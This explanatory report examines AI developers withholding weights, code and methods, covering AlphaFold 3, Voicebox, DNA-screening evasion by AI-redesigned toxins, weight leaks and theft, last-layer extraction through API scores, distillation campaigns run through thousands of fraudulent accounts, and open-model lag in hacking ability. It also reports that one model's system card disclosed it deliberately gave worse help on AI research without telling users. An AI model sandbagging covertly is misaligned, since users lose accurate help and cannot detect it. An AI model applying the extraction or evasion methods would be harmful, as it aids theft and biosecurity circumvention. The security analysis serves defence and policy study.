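Besides weights, a developer can withhold the code, methods or documentation that others would need to repeat or check a result. Google DeepMind did this with the protein model AlphaFold 3, Meta with the speech model Voicebox, and OpenAI with GPT-4. Other developers released open models of similar ability within about 16 months in each case, and much sooner in some. All three companies also withheld the weights, so missing code or methods can explain only part of the delay. Withholding is easier to justify in the case of a 2025 study of DNA screening, which left out a small amount of hazardous detail that few people need.

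### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that serve as drugs. DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of each step that a programmer still has to turn into working software.

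Roland Dunbrack, one of the journal's reviewers, asked for the code repeatedly but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists protested in a letter that rebuilding the program from the pseudocode would take months. They also complained that the website did not let anyone test the model on new drug-like molecules, although the paper emphasized the model's ability to handle them.

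*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal considers many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity. DeepMind's reason was that it thought a website struck the right balance between research access and commercial interests, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Undark points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. On the day of the launch, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind could release the model safely and that it added no material risk compared with similar tools already available. They were discussing a release through the website, but the comparison seems to apply to the weights too.

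DeepMind tried one control on misuse, an experiment in which its website refused a small number of viral protein sequences. This control works only while people depend on the website.

Soon after the protest began, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Before it did, the start-up Chai Discovery published a rival model.

| Date | Model | What people could obtain |
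|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Paper, pseudocode and limited use through a website |
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | Weights and code for non-commercial use; a free website that companies could also use |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Code for non-commercial use; weights for academics who applied |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | Weights, code and training data, for any use |
| January 2025 | Protenix | ByteDance's open-source model, based on AlphaFold 3's design |
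| February 2026 | Protenix-v1 | An improved version, for academic and commercial use |

Chai Discovery reported that its model had a success rate of 77% on a standard test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) also reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's, about a week after DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code.

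These groups could work quickly because DeepMind had published so much else. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* lists public sources for all the scientific data used in training, and its supplement describes the architecture and the training procedure. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, the restrictions also started a global race to build a version that companies could use. OpenAI had similarly encouraged reproductions of GPT-2 by refusing researchers access.

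Whether the new models were good enough depended on the task. The Boltz team released a successor in 2025, but acknowledged in *Boltz-2* that open models still trailed AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Protenix-v1 outperformed AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests in February 2026, with the same training-data cut-off, model size and computing budget. *Beyond AlphaFold 3* (Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues, November 2026) compared AlphaFold 3 with four newer models on 200 antibody complexes. Two open models, OpenDDE and Protenix-v2, came first and second.

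The delay was therefore longest for the most demanding users, such as companies designing antibody drugs, and shortest for anyone content with a roughly comparable tool. The references in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) show that DeepMind had not changed its terms for the weights by November 2026, two years after it wrote them. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic's business, but it would hardly deter someone planning a biological attack.

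### Voicebox

When Meta announced its speech model Voicebox in June 2023, it published a paper and sample recordings but withheld the weights and code, citing the risk of misuse. The model could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. An obvious danger was impersonation, such as a phone call in a relative's voice asking for money. Meta also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings.

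The programmer James Betker had already released a cruder substitute in 2022. His program, Tortoise, was slow but could imitate a speaker from a few short clips. In autumn 2023 the company Coqui published the weights of XTTS, which needed only a few seconds of speech. F5-TTS, which a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in October 2024, was closer to Voicebox in design. Like Voicebox, it learns by filling in a missing stretch of speech, using the text and the surrounding sound. Meta had explained this method in its paper, so other researchers had to write the code and train a model, but did not have to invent the approach.

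By January 2026 anyone could download Qwen3-TTS, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can speak ten languages and clones a voice from three seconds of audio. Microsoft withdrew its VibeVoice model in 2025, but other people's copies remain.

Other companies were already selling voice cloning online, so misusers did not have to wait for open weights. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary election. The man who made the recording used software from one such company, ElevenLabs, and told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

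Meta kept one good voice model from fraudsters for a while. But a scam call on a poor phone line does not require the best model, so fraudsters only had to wait for a passable one to become cheap and easy to use, which Meta could not control.

### GPT-4 and later models

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results and a long account of risks, but omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, as well as the hardware and computing power used. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change.

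In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with similar test results. It is hard to say how much of that gap was due to the missing details, because OpenAI had also withheld the weights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At that price, only other companies and governments, not fraudsters, could have used the training method.

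OpenAI's safety reason for withholding details still makes some sense if its rivals would have published their own weights, because slowing those rivals also delays people who would misuse the models. Chinese groups, for example, built similar models after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Withholding methods that make training cheaper matters most, since these methods bring a dangerous model within reach of smaller groups. The argument covers only details that would save a rival substantial work, and outsiders cannot easily tell which omitted details those are.

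Anthropic also disclosed some details and withheld others in 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with added safeguards, to the public. Both came with a long system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. But Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

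### Misusers and auditors

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly scored companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, though IBM does not build the most capable models and so has fewer dangerous abilities to worry about.

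Most of this information would be of little use to a criminal. Someone who writes phishing messages with a hosted chatbot does not need to know how much computing power went into training it, or how many other people ask it for medical advice. Outsiders who want to judge a developer's safety claims do need details, especially about testing. Suppose a company announces that its model refused every dangerous request in a test of n requests. If the true failure rate is p, and the requests were independent and typical of real ones, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

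p ≈ 3/n.

A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test of 30 might still comply with one in ten outside the test, compared with one in a thousand if the test had 3,000 requests. Publishing the number of requests tested does not help anyone misuse the model, but without it nobody outside the company can tell how much the result shows.

Documentation can also reveal a decision that users would object to. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give worse help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers were furious, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that users would at least be told. Users could hardly have discovered the practice on their own, because a deliberately poor answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

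Some documentation would help misusers, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or a set of test questions about biological weapons with the answers. A developer can withhold these and still publish the number of tests, the scoring method and the failure rate. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions were hard enough, unless the developer shows them to an independent examiner.

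### Disguised toxins and DNA screening

Microsoft researchers and their partners faced a similar choice when they found a flaw in the screening of DNA orders. Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer could order DNA that encodes a toxin, so the companies compare orders with known dangerous sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AI design tools can propose a different chain that should fold into the same shape, and so might do the same thing without closely matching a known dangerous sequence.

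In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used open-source tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. Nearly all the sequences they sent to four DNA companies passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official advised them against distributing their first paper on the problem.

They worked on the flaw in secret with DNA companies and biosecurity specialists. Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The group then tested whether similar fixes would work for 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. On average, the improved tools caught 97% of the rewritten proteins most likely to keep their function. Around July 2024, the group told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the improved software. Wittmann,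 Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, far longer than the first fix. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, while others thought such information too dangerous to share at all. When the authors submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked for some of them. The authors then divided the sensitive material into three tiers:

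- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
- the code for generating and testing them.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants must state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. The authors provided an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them.

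This material is much better suited to withholding than a model's weights are, because it is small and the paper makes sense without it. Readers can learn that rewritten proteins evaded the old software, and how much the new software helped, without seeing any dangerous sequences. Shevlane's argument is compatible with separating the two in this way. Few people need the withheld files, mainly those who build screening software or want to repeat the study, so a committee has time to consider each request. The companies that had to act were also easy to reach, because more than 40 companies and organisations belong to one consortium.

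The withheld software is built from open-source tools, so a skilled biologist might assemble something similar, and withholding the code mainly hinders people with less skill. The record of which sequences escaped screening is harder to replace, because an attacker would need the screening software or would have to place suspicious orders with DNA companies. The record also becomes less useful as companies update their software.

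Alexanian says the authors asked whether publishing each item would change the risk at all, given what was already public. This let them restore a good deal of information they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Even that version had persuaded some biologists who were used to warnings about AI and biosecurity with little data behind them.

The improved screening has held up fairly well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could evade it by ordering a disguised gene in short pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins, most of them rewritten, into fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides (DNA letters). Without further changes, two of the four tools reliably detected dangerous sequences from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two performed better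 than before. Proteins that share less than about 30% of their sequence with the natural version could still escape, but current AI tools seem largely unable to design working proteins that different. Wittmann and colleagues again placed their data with IBBIS. Secrecy gave the companies time to repair the flaw, though nobody knows whether anyone would have exploited it in the meantime.

Other researchers want to apply graded access more widely. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes it for tools that could make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, and a separate proposal would sort biological data into levels of risk. Far more scientists need these tools and data than need the files held by IBBIS, and some may need them urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such data levels would have worked early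 in the outbreak. A week's wait for a committee's approval does little harm when someone wants to repeat a published study, but could lead to deaths when the data are about a new virus.

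## Can a withheld model be leaked, stolen or copied through its answers?

A developer that withholds a model can still lose control of it. Someone authorised to hold the weights may leak them, an intruder may steal them, or a competitor may train a new model on the original's answers. The best-known leak is of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. No leading AI company appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights, though these companies' defences are probably too weak to stop the most capable states. OpenAI and Anthropic say that rivals now copy their models through their answers on a large scale, but this method transfers some abilities much better than others.

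### Leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers and government organisations that it approved, arguing that limited access to large models was holding back research on their biases and other faults. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, according to *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, a Verge article reposted by Future Timeline. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and found them identical.

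Meta said the leak would not end its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, summarises a letter that June in which the two US senators complained that Meta seemed to have done minimal vetting of applicants. The leak shows how quickly a restriction can fail, but if the senators were right, it is weak evidence against careful vetting of a small group.

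Customers can leak a model too. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Mistral had given the copy a watermark, a hidden mark that may help a developer find out who leaked a file but does not stop other people from using it.

People can also pass on access to a hosted model. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as a serious security lapse. But there is no sign that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

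### Theft

The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding the building. It defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

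| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random | Multifactor login; limits on who can reach sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
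| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except when in use |

RAND focused on weights because a thief who steals them avoids nearly all the expense of making a model. The thief may even be able to infer the model's design from the weights, and RAND estimated that running a leading model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

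The size of the largest models helps the defender, because their weights take up terabytes. If the weights occupy S bytes and data can leave the server at no more than r bytes a second, copying them takes at least

t = S/r seconds.

Two terabytes would take about 23 days to transfer out at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second, so limiting the transfer speed gives the company time to notice. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too damaging to legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not be secure unless it cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

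RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos incident, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic describes itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including those of organised criminals and corporate spies. But Anthropic's standard does not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This is a large exception, because an outsider can hack an employee's computer and use that employee's access. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's claim falls somewhat short of that level.

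Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security between about SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*. The framework reserves the highest of these levels for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The article notes that DeepMind calls these recommendations, and that outsiders cannot hold it to them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of detailed data centre requirements for SL5, the top level.

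Smaller companies have lost weights to intruders. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models were soon circulating online. No such theft has been confirmed at a larger company, but that is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret while using the model.

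Such a theft would therefore benefit different people than the LLaMA leak did. A spy agency that stole the weights would gain a dangerous ability, perhaps without any ordinary criminal getting it. A gang might sell the weights or post them online, which would have the same effect as a public release.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explains that a developer's technical know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so it can't be locked away like a single file. An employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. Companies that leave methods out of their papers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, can therefore have those methods leaked or stolen even if their weights stay secure.

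### Recovering weights from answers

A model's answers depend on its weights, so in principle the answers reveal something about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only ordinary customer access to recover the last layer of two commercial models exactly, apart from one ambiguity.

The attack relies on a fact about the last step of a language model's calculation, which is

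z = Wg.

Here g is a list of d numbers that the earlier layers calculate from the prompt, W is the last layer's table of weights, and z is a list of scores, one for each token the model might produce next. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d is often only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways, whatever the prompts. Someone who collects more than d lists of scores can work out d, which many companies keep secret, and then W.

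Different tables can produce the same scores. For any invertible d × d matrix A, (WA)(A⁻¹g) equals Wg, so the attacker learns W only up to multiplication by an unknown A.

Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, Carlini and colleagues found d and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

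The method recovers only a model's last layer, which nobody can run on its own. It does not extend to the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights, and it needs more information about the scores than a chat window gives. It therefore threatens the secrecy of a model's design but has little bearing on misuse.

### Distillation

Distillation ignores the original weights and copies what the model does. The copier sends questions x₁, x₂, … to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and collects its answers y₁, y₂, …. The copier then trains another model, the student, to make those answers more probable, by lowering

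L = −Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where q is the probability that the student gives to an answer. The student may have a different design and size from the teacher, and its weights will be different numbers.

Copying a model through its answers can be cheap for someone who already has a reasonably good model to train. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did.

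Companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation against the wishes of the original model's owner. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

#### The accusations

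In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no figures. DeepSeek later wrote, in material published with a *Nature* paper on R1, that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output in a late stage of training its base model, but that web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on some of a rival model's output without querying the model.

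Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns by three Chinese developers, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and the use of software tools |
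| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. Across the three campaigns, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which may not look suspicious. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

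In June, Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and tied 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). On 8 September several US agencies issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies.

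OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month was narrower and concerned its models' hidden reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI hides most of this text from users. The full reasoning is valuable training material because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 requests designed to extract it, sent from 4,000 accounts, an average of only four per account.

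China's commerce ministry called the US government's claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also stresses, correctly, that the industry widely accepts the technique, but this does not answer the charge about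 fraudulent accounts.

Outsiders can't easily check that charge. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity, but it did not publish the underlying records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. In July, OpenAI's president had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had learned from OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites its findings to support limits on chip exports to China, which it already favoured. Still, the detail of Anthropic's account makes it seem likely that large-scale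 distillation happened.

#### How much ability does distillation transfer?

The Frontier Model Forum writes that distillation can pass on abilities with "minimal performance loss". This is plausible when a company distils its own model, but a rival who sees only the answers has less information to train on.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested early copies of ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters at first thought the copies were about as good as the original. More careful tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident style but gained little or no factual accuracy, except on the kinds of tasks well covered by their training examples. Using a better base model improved the results more than additional imitation training did.

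Reasoning ability transfers better, at least when the student model is trained on the teacher's full reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on examples produced with its much larger model, R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%. This helps to explain why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and why others might want to extract it.

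The student model in these experiments already had extensive knowledge. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Distillation can thus improve a good model, but a developer must still build or download that model first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

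Abilities that a hosted model refuses to demonstrate should be harder to copy, because a model that declines to write attack code, for instance, gives a copier few examples to learn from. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at exploiting security flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this as support for the accusations that Moonshot copied Claude. But the gap is weak evidence of copying, because K3 could have had the same weakness even if Moonshot had trained it without Claude.

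The main danger to the public comes after the copying, if the copier publishes the new model's weights, as several of the accused companies do. A fraudster is unlikely to run 24,000 accounts and train a model, but could download a published one. Anthropic warns that such a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Which kinds of withholding are at risk?

The danger depends on who can already reach the model.

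| Who can use the model | Leak of weights | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients, who hold the weights | By any recipient or employee | From the developer or any recipient | By any recipient |
| The public, through hosted access | By an employee | From the developer or its cloud provider | By anyone who can get enough accounts |
| Selected customers, through hosted access | By an employee | From the developer or its cloud provider | By a customer, or someone using a customer's account |
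| Only the developer's staff | By an employee | From the developer | By staff only |

Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, but they can still steal its weights. When a developer offers the public hosted access, it can guard the weights well, but outsiders can use the model's answers to distill it. Limiting hosted access to selected customers makes distillation harder, because a copier has fewer accounts to hide among.

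Closing one route may gain a developer less time than it expects. Commey treats each route to a substitute as having a constant chance per year of succeeding, independently of the others. The rates then add up:

λ = λ(leak) + λ(theft) + λ(distillation) + λ(independent development),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose that for some adversary the four rates are 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The average wait is about 13 months. Preventing every leak and theft would lengthen it only to 15 months, and preventing distillation alone would lengthen it to 22. These rates are invented, and the routes are not really independent, because a laboratory that distils a rival's model also speeds up its own research. For a model that few others could build or distil, leaks and theft would make up most of λ, and better security would gain far more time.

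## How long does it take others to build an equivalent?

In 2026, open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models about four to seven months after the closed models came out. The lag varies by task, and past averages are a poor guide to how soon someone will match a sudden advance. A developer that withholds its weights also depends on everyone else who can build a similar model to withhold theirs, because a single public release makes the ability available to everyone. The United States and China have both drawn up controls on AI exports, but they exempted models that are already public.

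### Measuring the lag

The release-date lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

gap = D − T,

where D is the release date of the open model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high on the same index of general ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 had therefore caught up with an older model, and the calculation cannot show how long an open model would take to catch up with the newest one.

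The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured in July 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

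At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then tested longer attacks on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with flaws for the model to find and use. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

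AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may stall on a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going, and the results do not show which. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI did not adjust its setup to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

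The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so a fairer comparison is between tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. These cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 compared with $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 compared with $0.28 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers, so real costs may differ. Such savings would help most with crimes that are profitable only when repeated against thousands of targets.

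### The test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and was about to publish its weights. The assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models, especially at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

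The main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a flaw and earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working exploit. At the last stage, arbitrary code execution, an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, but the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

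The gap was narrower on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

These results were preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone. The two institutes also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so the lag in ability may overstate the lag in usefulness to a misuser.

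### Why the lag differs between tasks

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the lag in general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open models, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Published figures may therefore differ partly because they define catching up differently.

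Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also depends on the ability. For general ability, the lag had grown slightly by 2026 from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. AISI found that the lag for hacking had shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

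Developers influence these differences by choosing what to train for. A company that wants its model to write software will train it heavily on programming, and may leave other skills to improve as a side effect. Developers can also train for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers focus more on raising public scores. This would make the true lag longer than it appears from public scores.

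Comparing models from every period on a single set of benchmarks can also mislead, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. A test that nearly every current model can pass will show no lag even when the best closed model is far ahead, and a test that no open model can pass leaves the length of the lag unknown.

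Epoch AI also leaves out models without enough public scores, and companies do not always release their most capable models. This omission matters when judging a decision to withhold a model completely, because outsiders then have no score to compare with their own.

### Sudden advances

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months was "not predictive" of how soon open models would match them.

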